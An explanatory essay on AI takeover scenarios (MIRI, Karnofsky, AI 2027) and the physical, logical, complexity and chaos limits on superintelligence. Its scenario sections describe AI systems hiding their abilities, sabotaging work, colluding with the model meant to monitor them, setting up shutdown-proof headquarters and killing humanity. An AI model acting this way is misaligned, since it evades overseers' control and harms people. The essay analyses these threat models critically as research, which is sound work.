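# What takeover scenarios assume about superintelligence: unlimited intelligence, physical strength, and AI systems uniting against humans

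## What do takeover scenarios assume about superintelligence?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems irreversibly gain control of humanity's future against its will. Arguments that it could happen usually involve superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at almost all mental tasks. No such system exists, so the arguments consist largely of theory and of scenarios that describe step by step how events might go. Sceptics often reply that the scenarios work only if the AI has something close to magic, with practically unlimited intelligence, overwhelming physical power, and the support of every other AI system. This objection is about what an AI could do, which is a separate dispute from whether it would want to do it.

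### The terms

The idea of superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. He called this process an intelligence explosion. The best-known modern definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

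Neither man specified how far above humans the machine has to be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, comes closest to giving a figure. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at about the level of the median human on most mental tasks. A superintelligence, in the report's definition, has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, a group about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. It has to do so in virtually every field and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with better tools they might first build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem for them. A program that is superhuman in only one field, as AlphaGo is at the board game Go, does not qualify.

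Unlike a person, an AI system can be copied exactly, including its memories. Its operators can speed it up, pause it, or run more copies wherever they have the hardware. Each running copy is called an instance. Genewein and colleagues therefore allow for a single superintelligence made up of millions of instances working in parallel, so "one AI" and "many AIs" are harder to tell apart than the terms suggest.

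Bostrom also coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder, human or AI, dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) applies the term to whichever actor first develops AI powerful enough to let that actor stop every rival programme by threat or force and make its dominance permanent. In a takeover scenario, the AI itself has this advantage over all of humanity.

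### Three scenarios

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes a takeover by a single AI. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* gives what he called a lower bound on how this might happen. The AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, gets an unwitting person to mix the products, and builds on the result until it has nanotechnology that kills everyone at once. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which Rob Bensinger mainly wrote and which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reviewed, restates the argument without these steps. Yudkowsky and Soares also made the argument in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

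MIRI asks the reader to picture, at a minimum, a small nation whose people are all brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each calendar week gives them ten thousand weeks of thought, or a little under two hundred years. MIRI argues that such a nation would win a conflict because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. It grants that thinking ten thousand times faster does not mean inventing ten thousand times faster, because testing prototypes takes time, but says a fast thinker could get by with fewer tests. Space probe designers rely on careful planning and inexpensive simulations because launching one probe after another would be too expensive, and a superintelligence could approach every project this way. MIRI also expects it to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which would let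 it run experiments and build things much faster than at human scale. In MIRI's scenario, it would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, and it could prepare several attempts at once, only one of which would have to succeed.

Holden Karnofsky, then a leading grant-maker in the field, doubted that the danger depends on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes AI systems with roughly human abilities and argues that they would be dangerous because there could be so many of them. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US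 armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then increase their numbers by earning money, renting more hardware and finding ways to run more efficiently.

Because humans could still switch off the servers, the AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario need what he calls a headquarters, a property where they can run safe from shutdown. They might get one by recruiting human allies to rent buildings in their own names, or by faking a company's records so that its server farm appears to be doing its ordinary work. From there they would build up weapons and robots until AI systems elsewhere could join in. Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger. One system that broke out could rent computers through human helpers and copy itself, and it would have little competition for the space.

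The third scenario is the most detailed and the most widely read. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 in 2025, and Rodriguez and Cox wrote a year later that millions of people had read it, including the US vice-president. It has two endings. In the bad one, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a model, Agent-4, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-4 has developed goals of its own. An older model that monitors it finds signs of sabotage, but an oversight committee votes six to four to continue anyway. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company.

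AI 2027 then turns mostly to politics. Agent-5 makes itself useful to officials and generals, who give it more and more authority. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two systems have different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each encourages its own government to fear the other country's weapons, and the resulting arms race fills new industrial zones with factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The humans believe it serves both nations, but it actually carries out a compromise between the two AI systems, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

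These scenarios all end in AI takeover but otherwise have little in common. MIRI's requires an AI with a very large intellectual lead, but it doesn't require allies among other AI systems. Karnofsky's doesn't require such a lead, but it would fail if the AI copies did not work together. In AI 2027, the AIs have a large lead and many robots, yet the outcome still depends on a bargain between two systems that might have fought each other.

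### Strong and weak forms

Each of the three disputed assumptions has a strong and a weak version, and people on the two sides of the argument often have different versions in mind. In the strong versions, a superintelligence has unlimited intelligence and overwhelming physical strength, and AI systems automatically unite against humans. The weak versions assume only the minimum that a takeover argument needs.

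| Assumption | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The AI's intelligence has no practical limit, and thought alone solves any problem | The AI is enough better than people, at the tasks that decide a conflict, to win it |
| Physical power | The AI commands overwhelming force of its own | The AI can get enough done in the physical world, through whatever means it finds, to win and to keep running |
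| Unity | AI systems side with each other against humans because they are AI systems | Enough AI systems act together, or stay out of the way, for long enough |

The weak form of the assumption about intelligence contains two claims. One is that there is headroom, meaning a gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. The other is about returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves when its intelligence rises and its other resources stay the same. A game can have plenty of headroom but low returns if luck or money decides the outcome.

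The weak form of the physical assumption requires effectors, meaning anything through which a system acts on the world, such as a robot, a weapon or a hired person. It also requires self-sufficiency if the AI intends to do without people afterwards, because its computers will still need power, repairs and replacement. The weak form of the unity assumption covers many instances of one model with one set of goals, as well as coalitions of systems with different goals that act together because each expects to gain.

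### Who asserts the strong forms?

Proponents mostly describe superintelligence by comparing it with humans. For MIRI, a superintelligence "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", and in AI 2027 it is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of premises, condenses fourteen chains from twelve speakers into the argument that a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. The first premise is that AI systems become "vastly more capable", not that their capability is unlimited. Six further chains, from four speakers, begin with AI that surpasses human-level intelligence and end with humans unable to control it or negotiate with it. The speakers are few and the wording is a summary, but the longer texts make similar comparisons. Genewein and colleagues, who think it unlikely that AI would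 level off near human intelligence, state that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They add that progress far beyond the human level doesn't guarantee a cure for ageing or nanobots that reshape matter at will.

Takeover scenarios also need not assume that AI systems have physical strength or unite against humans. Karnofsky compares his AI systems to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet, so they begin with no physical force. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues do not claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and they say the plot would hold up if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. MIRI assumes that superintelligences with different goals would be rivals. It argues that a superintelligence would want humans out of the way partly because they might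 build such a rival.

An influential version of the strong forms comes from *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly published in The Technium in 2017. Kelly found five assumptions behind the fear of a takeover and thought none of them had evidence: AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate; it will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours; silicon can house human intelligence; intelligence can expand without limit; and an exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems. The last two are the strong form of the assumption about intelligence. His list doesn't include physical force or AI systems uniting.

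Kelly first attacks the idea that intelligence is a single scale, like loudness, on which a machine might go higher than we do. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel, for example, remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. If there is no single scale, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Kelly also makes an engineering argument that no design can be best in every respect at once. He concludes that machines will beat us at many things, but no single machine will beat us at everything.

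The argument about scales is mainly an objection to the diagrams. Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains, and a machine could meet it even if each domain had its own scale. Genewein and colleagues do rely on a single number, a measure devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight, but they accept that a real system may be far above humans at one task and below them at another. The argument about trade-offs, if it is right, is an objection to the definition itself, because it implies that nothing will ever meet it.

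Kelly argues that because temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, intelligence is presumably finite too, and human intelligence might be near the limit or even at it. He also argues against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thought holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, he says, and cells grow at their own pace however smart the observer is. MIRI concedes a similar point about tests. Kelly and MIRI disagree about how much experimentation a very good planner could avoid, but neither claims it could avoid all of it.

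Kelly names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, Sam Harris and Bill Gates as people who take the takeover scenario seriously, but he quotes none of them saying that intelligence is infinite. The one enthusiast he quotes, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, made the much more modest claim that each further level of ability takes an exponential increase in computing and complexity. Kelly also admits that he may be wrong, and he supports work on giving AI systems values that match ours.

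There is better evidence that people hold the strong forms as a mental picture. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Wulfsohn (2018) describes how he became convinced that a superintelligent machine would arrive suddenly, with abilities that humans could neither imagine nor counter, and would hold complete power over humanity. If asked for a probability, he would have put it well below one half, but the scenario still filled his thoughts. The alternatives, such as a slow rise past the human level or humans keeping control, felt unreal to him. He attributes this partly to science fiction and lively prose, and partly to the high value he placed on his own intelligence.

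Wulfsohn still called the god scenario a real possibility that deserved preparation. In the discussion below the essay, he separates two ideas he had merged when picturing it: a mind that only thinks faster and remembers more than we do, and a mind with concepts that no human could grasp in any amount of time. Another commenter there claims that most people who work on extinction risk from AI reject the extreme version, and that those who accept it are mostly connected with MIRI, though not everyone at MIRI does. This is one reader's impression from eight years ago, but it suggests where the strong forms are easiest to find.

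### Where the scenarios come close

MIRI comes closest to assuming unlimited intelligence when it compares the world to chess. Stockfish, the leading chess program, beats any human alive, and MIRI expects AI to outmatch people in the world at large in the same way once it can "play that game at all". MIRI holds that the real world is worse for us than the chessboard because it offers the stronger player many more moves. The passage cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has also called the world a larger chessboard. The comparison doesn't assert that intelligence is unlimited. But chess players start with equal pieces and see the whole board, so a reader who applies the comparison to the world assumes without noticing that skill decides everything. Similarly, MIRI first writes that the superintelligence would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week, and only afterwards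 explains why thinking time and progress are different.

The physical claims get stronger towards the end of each story. MIRI writes that self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat alone. In a side note to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether an automated economy might eventually grow like an alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. By 2029 in their story, everyone knows that the machines would win any fight. This overwhelming force is a result of earlier events in the story, not a starting assumption. Officials waived the rules, investors paid for the factories, and human workers built them under Agent-5's direction. In late 2027, before any of this, Agent-5 holds off from an open coup because humans could probably still shut it down.

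Of the three assumptions, unity among AI systems is the least consistent. In AI 2027, the 400,000 copies of Agent-5 form "a near-perfect hive mind", and Agent-4, which is supposed to help monitor Agent-5, colludes with it. This is close to automatic solidarity, though the story does give a reason, which is that Agent-4 built Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. But Agent-3 informs on Agent-4 to the humans. The bargain with DeepCent-2 goes through quickly, and both sides make it to avoid a war with each other. A sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops the assumption of one dominant American company and gives OpenBrain two competitors, each only a month behind.

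Karnofsky comes closest to assuming the strong form of unity, and he does so openly. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, then works out who would win. To the objection that rival companies and governments would each have their own AI and so hold one another in check, he answers that this balance of power doesn't help if the systems on all sides are willing to coordinate against humans. He leaves the question of why they would be willing for later essays. A commenter on the essay saw no clear answer, but thought common goals were at least fairly likely among systems built by very similar methods.

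## What can no computer do, however intelligent?

Kelly was right that intelligence must have limits, and physicists and logicians have worked some of them out exactly. Genewein and colleagues list the main ones in a table under six headings: fundamental physics, the fact that the world runs in real time, the effort of moving matter, incomplete knowledge, computational complexity, and logic. They don't quantify these limits. Numbers matter because a limit can protect people from a more intelligent machine only if it lies close to what people can already do.

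### Speed, energy and storage

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. This limits how large a fast mind can be. If two halves of an AI ran on opposite sides of the Earth, each would wait at least 0.13 seconds for a reply from the other. An AI that thought ten thousand times faster than a person, as in MIRI's picture, could do more than twenty minutes' worth of human thinking in that time. The halves would work more like two separate minds exchanging messages than like one mind.

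Computing also takes energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Erasure reduces the bit's possible states from two to one, and the disorder that the memory loses leaves as heat. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine with one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

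Today's machines are far from Landauer's limit. A gigawatt data centre can run roughly half a million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about two kilowatts each with cooling and networking. Each chip performs at best about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit calculations a second, so the whole site performs around 10²¹. With the same power, Landauer's limit would permit some 350 million erasures for every one of those calculations. A conventional circuit erases many bits per calculation, perhaps a thousand, which still leaves room for an improvement of several hundred thousand times. These figures are rough, but an error of a factor of ten would still leave a wide gap.

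The limit applies only to erasing bits, so a reversible computer, which can run each of its steps backwards, could in principle use less energy, though nobody has built a useful one at scale. Cooling the chips doesn't help on Earth. Each erasure takes less energy at a lower temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine as efficient as the brain could therefore do the thinking of fifty million people on the power supply of a one-gigawatt data centre. That efficiency is physically possible, because brains already have it.

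Physics also limits how fast matter can process information and how much it can hold. Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. He combined Einstein's equation for the energy in a mass with the quantum-mechanical limit on how fast a system with a given energy can change. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a region's size and energy limit how much information it can hold. For an object with the mass and size of a human brain, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. A hard drive weighing somewhat less stores about 10¹⁴ bits.

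These figures rule out literally unlimited intelligence, since nothing with a finite supply of matter and energy can think without limit. But they are no reason to expect machines to level off near human intelligence.

### The halting problem and Gödel's theorems

Some tasks are impossible even for a computer with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing found the best-known example, the halting problem, in 1936. Suppose a program H could correctly report, for any program and input, whether the program would ever stop. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H reports that it would stop, D runs forever, and if H reports that it would run forever, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports. H is wrong either way, so H cannot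 exist.

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof five years earlier. If a set of axioms is free of contradictions, rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, then some statements in its language can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, stresses that this limit applies to any agent that reasons by a computable procedure, whatever its computing power. Ganguly also sketches a proof that no such agent can work out, for every system, how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate.

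A superintelligence therefore could not prove every mathematical truth. It also could not have one method for checking whether every possible program halts, including every possible design for its own successor. But the halting problem rules out only a method that works for all programs. An AI could still prove that particular programs halt, as programmers do now, and could make this easier by writing code in a form that suits the proof.

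People face the same limits unless human thought does something that no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics beyond the reach of computation. Genewein and colleagues mention his proposal as a dissent from the widely accepted view that a computer can simulate any finite physical process. Even if Penrose is right, it isn't clear how useful the advantage would be. Gödel's unprovable statements are mostly artificial constructions, and the outcome of a war or an election is unlikely to depend on one.

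### The most intelligent agent possible

Theorists have also described an agent that no other could surpass, at least by one definition of intelligence. Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the DeepMind report, calls it AIXI. It acts, its surroundings respond with an observation and a numerical reward, and it acts again. AIXI starts with no information about its world, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. Each world μ begins with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so every extra bit halves the weight. After each observation, AIXI adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, which lowers or removes the weights of worlds that fit badly. It then works through its possible future actions and chooses the one that leads to the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining worlds. It explores without being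 instructed to, because trying something new is sometimes the best way to earn more reward later.

The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence uses the same weights. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable worlds and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in world μ. AIXI has the highest score possible. It won't do best in every single world, since some worlds punish exactly what AIXI would do, but no other agent does better on this average.

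No computer can run AIXI. To find the weights, it would need the shortest program for every world, and to find out which worlds fit its observations, it would have to run all the programs and wait for their output. Some never produce any, and because of the halting problem, no general method can distinguish those from the slow ones. Hutter's cut-down version considers only programs up to a chosen length and runs each for a fixed time. Its work per decision doubles with every extra bit of length, so at 300 bits it would have more programs to consider than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better approximations exist, and one that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011 learned to play a simplified Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues still regard the brute-force versions as mainly of theoretical interest, because even steady gains in intelligence would require very rapid growth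 in computing power.

On this definition, intelligence has a maximum that real machines can approach but never reach. Nobody knows how far below it humans are, because the score, like AIXI itself, cannot be computed. AIXI is also an odd model of a real machine because it cannot reason about its own hardware or about another AIXI. It considers only computable worlds, and since it is not computable, none of those worlds can contain it. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory that deals with both problems.

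### Complexity and the travelling salesman

Many problems that a computer can solve in principle take too long in practice. Complexity theory studies how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. Its standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, so trying them all already takes a lot of computation.

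A method called dynamic programming takes far less work than trying every tour. It stores only the shortest route for each set of cities that the salesman might have visited so far and each city where he might now be. There are 2ⁿ sets, n possible current cities and up to n next steps, so the work grows as n²2ⁿ. Each extra city still slightly more than doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast can handle only about one more city in the same time. If the gigawatt data centre above performed 10²¹ steps a second, and memory were no obstacle, it could handle 73 cities in a day. A machine at Landauer's limit, with one erasure per step, would be 350 million times faster and could handle 101 cities, 28 more than the data centre.

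Yet mathematicians have found the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden and proved that no shorter one exists, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June the team had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long, less than a hundredth of one per cent. They closed the gap in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single computer. Dynamic programming would have needed a number of steps with more than 7,500 digits.

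The two results are compatible because the n²2ⁿ method does the same amount of work on every map of the same size. Real maps have structure, and a program that exploits it can rule out vast numbers of bad tours at once. No one has found a method that is fast on every possible map, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Whether one does is the open question of whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers are quick to check also has a quick method for finding them.

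### Gwern's reply to the complexity argument

The writer Ramez Naam used growth rates like these to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence. If the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold made a similar but looser argument, that people who work on computationally hard mathematics will never run out of work.

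The fullest answer is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern first lists the argument's unstated assumptions. Most of an intelligent agent's tasks must be computationally hard. Agents must be able to solve only small instances of these tasks, so that the best agent solves slightly larger ones than its rivals. Solving the larger ones must bring only slightly greater rewards, and the extra rewards must add up to little over time, even when there are many such agents. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

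An agent usually doesn't need an exact answer in the worst case, but the first step assumes that it does. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that steers badly will manage well enough once someone has stuck barcodes to the floor.

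Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors. If one machine takes a thousand times longer than another on every problem, the theory puts them in the same class, even if only the faster one answers in time to act on the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that robots could defeat humanity with rules of thumb that were imperfect but better than ours, without solving every hard problem quickly.

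Gwern's last main point is that small advantages can decide contests and accumulate. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, reached a peak rating of about 2882, and the best program of 2016 had about 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game, and it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. This calculation ignores draws, but they wouldn't help Carlsen much. Gwern also responds to Naam's point about shrinking successors by noting that an AI can always make one exactly as intelligent as itself by copying its own files.

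### How well the reply holds up

Events in late 2026 were an unusual test of how little worst-case theory constrains practice. Since 1999 many researchers had relied on the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n switches, each involving at most three of them, and the task is to find out whether some setting satisfies the whole list. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with n. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated algorithm whose worst-case running time grows more slowly than that. An independent review was still under way in November, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

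The new algorithms broke a limit that most of the field believed in, but almost nothing changed in practice. Fortnow notes that they bring no gain for the travelling salesman problem, for which the best exact methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculates when Anthropic's method would overtake the best existing ones. Even with his improvements, and on sparse lists that suit it, this happens only at around 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. His paper is a preprint that he wrote with Anthropic's models, but both companies also state in their papers that their algorithms are not meant for use. Gwern mentions that ordinary programs have for years solved particular problems of this type with more than 90 million conditions.

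*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results built on the old hypothesis still hold in slightly weaker form if a conjecture from 1990 is true. AI systems have also established new limits. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof that rules out a class of large speed-ups from quantum computers. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim to have proved that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices must grow as about n^2.25. Language models spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication, so if the proof is correct, it limits every future language model.

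Myhrvold's example has become much less convincing. Finding proofs is about as hard as a task can be in complexity theory, and Gödel's theorem applies to it directly. Those limits apply equally to humans and AI, yet AI systems have settled questions that had defeated human experts for decades. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* interviews three of the experts most involved, including Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi. He expects AI to take over much or most of the problem-solving in his field.

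Encryption is a harder case for Gwern's argument. Approximation is useless against a good cipher, because a nearly correct key decrypts nothing, and designers deliberately choose hard cases. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. At Landauer's limit, with a single erasure per guess, a gigawatt machine would need around 10⁴⁰ years to try them all. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, but cryptographers have attacked the standard ciphers for decades without finding a practical one. Gwern answers with the example of the US National Security Agency, which mostly gets at data without breaking the ciphers. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe how the agency planted devices in computers on their way to customers and tapped the cables between data centres. A superintelligence that couldn't break a cipher could try the same methods, but it would need access to the right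 people or equipment.

The weakest part of the reply concerns small advantages. Gwern's examples are horse races, investment, chess and other contests in which a narrow winner takes most of the prize. In other contests the returns to intelligence may be low, and we can't use complexity theory to determine which kind a takeover would be. Gwern also assumes that AI will pass the human level before self-improvement stops. The physical limits leave ample room for this, but they don't show that any particular method will achieve it. His essay refutes an argument that AI must have small effects, but it doesn't show that the effects will be large. He accepts this when he concludes that complexity classes are little guide to what any particular agent can do.

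### What follows for a contest with humans

A superintelligence could not be omniscient, because there would be truths it could not prove and facts its instruments could not detect. It could not be omnipotent either, because physical law would limit its signals, energy and experiments. Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to use these general limits to predict specifics, such as whether a superintelligence could simulate a whole human brain.

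It is even harder to predict from these limits who would win a conflict. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and can then draw against any opponent, however intelligent. People would have the same protection against a superintelligence if they were already close to the best possible performance at research, hacking, persuasion and strategy, but nothing in physics, logic or complexity theory suggests that they are.

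## How far ahead can any mind predict, and how much can it learn from little data?

A superintelligence could not play noughts and crosses better than people, who can already play it perfectly. It may also do little better than people at a task that is too hard for any mind to do well. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that predicting the future is often such a task. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics, and ask what it still could not foresee.

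The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace took the opposite view in 1814, writing that a mind that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything could calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson reply that no real mind would know the positions exactly, and that in many systems approximate knowledge soon becomes useless for predicting them.

### The prediction horizon

These systems are chaotic, which means that a small error in measuring their starting state grows exponentially. If the error is δ₀ at the start, after a time t it is about δ₀e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the system's rate of error growth. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of size Δ can therefore predict the system until about

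t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

This time is the prediction horizon. Better instruments make δ₀ smaller, but the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ₀, so each tenfold improvement adds only a fixed amount of time. Extra thinking doesn't extend the horizon once the forecaster knows the equations and can solve them.

Pinball shows how quickly a small prediction error can grow. Suppose a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the next. If the ball's path differs from the predicted one by a tiny distance d, it hits the disk at a point where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/2 (in radians, with d in centimetres). Reflection doubles that difference to at least d. Over the 5 cm to the next disk, the real and predicted paths drift at least 5d apart, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

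If a player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error reaches 1 cm after ln(10⁸)/ln 5, or about 11, bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ln(1000)/ln 5, or about 4, bounces. The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics limits this precision to very roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres for an 80-gram steel ball. Even with that precision, a player could predict only about 21 bounces.

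*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, gives a similar example. An object moves once a second, and its new position is the square of its old position, minus 1.9. If the starting position is off by one atom's width, predictions hold for 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more accurately extends this to 74 seconds. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than humans at predicting and planning, but concedes that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

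### Are people predictable?

Heninger and Johnson are most interested in what chaos means for human behaviour. Single neurons and small networks of them behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atom-sized differences until they change what a person does, or whether some more stable level in between smooths them out. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, and especially to control one person precisely for a long time.

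A superintelligence might also be unable to practise on a simulated copy of a person. To simulate a brain, a programmer has to replace each neuron with a simpler model that behaves the same way. If neurons amplify tiny differences, there may be no such model, and the programmer would have to simulate proteins or even atoms.

Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that many tasks still have ample room for improvement, and that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. A forecaster can't know the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but can be confident that July will be warmer than January. In some systems, possibly including human societies, the statistics also shift unpredictably.

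It matters a great deal whether a takeover plan depends on predicting a single case or an average. A fraudster who emails a million people doesn't need to know which of them will reply. Similarly, a plan that needs some official, somewhere, to take a bribe is much less vulnerable to any chaos in one person's brain than a plan that depends on one general's decision on one afternoon.

### Two replies

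One reply to the argument that a superintelligence can't plan far ahead, because chaos makes prediction impossible, is that the same reasoning applies to humans. Yet humans build cities and win wars by finding the parts of the world that are regular enough to rely on. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if it left almost no regularities to find beyond those that humans already use.

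Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also argues that prediction has limits, but that this doesn't mean humans are close to them. Sotala draws on psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 comparison of professions. Weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots become very good at their work, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't. In fields like these last four, experienced people may do little better than beginners. Sotala attributes the difference to feedback, since a weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns the result.

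Most of the weak professions on Shanteau's list try to predict people, but the list doesn't show why they do poorly. People may be inherently hard to predict, as Heninger and Johnson suspect. Or a parole officer, for example, may see too few cases and learn the outcomes too late, in which case an AI that talked with millions of people and saw how they responded might do much better.

The other reply is that an agent may be able to steer a system it can't forecast. In the pinball example, suppose the player can nudge the ball after every bounce. The error then grows for only one bounce at a time, so a player who can correct the ball's position to within 2 mm will keep it within 1 cm of the planned path throughout the game. Someone who only watches needs atomic precision to predict 11 bounces. Real experts use an even simpler method. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that will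 return it to them, and keep it away from the disks.

Speed can also make up for poor prediction. Fusion reactors hold a turbulent plasma in place by adjusting their magnets thousands of times a second, with control systems that nobody would call intelligent. A pendulum will even balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

Steering does require the right access, though. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people would learn to control the weather where they couldn't predict it, but nobody can yet steer a storm. That would take a great deal of equipment in the right places and the ability to predict what each push would do. An AI that advised a president every day could watch how its advice was received and adjust it. Chaos would be a much greater obstacle for an AI that had to set events in motion and then wait in hiding for a year.

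### How far AI has moved the weather horizon

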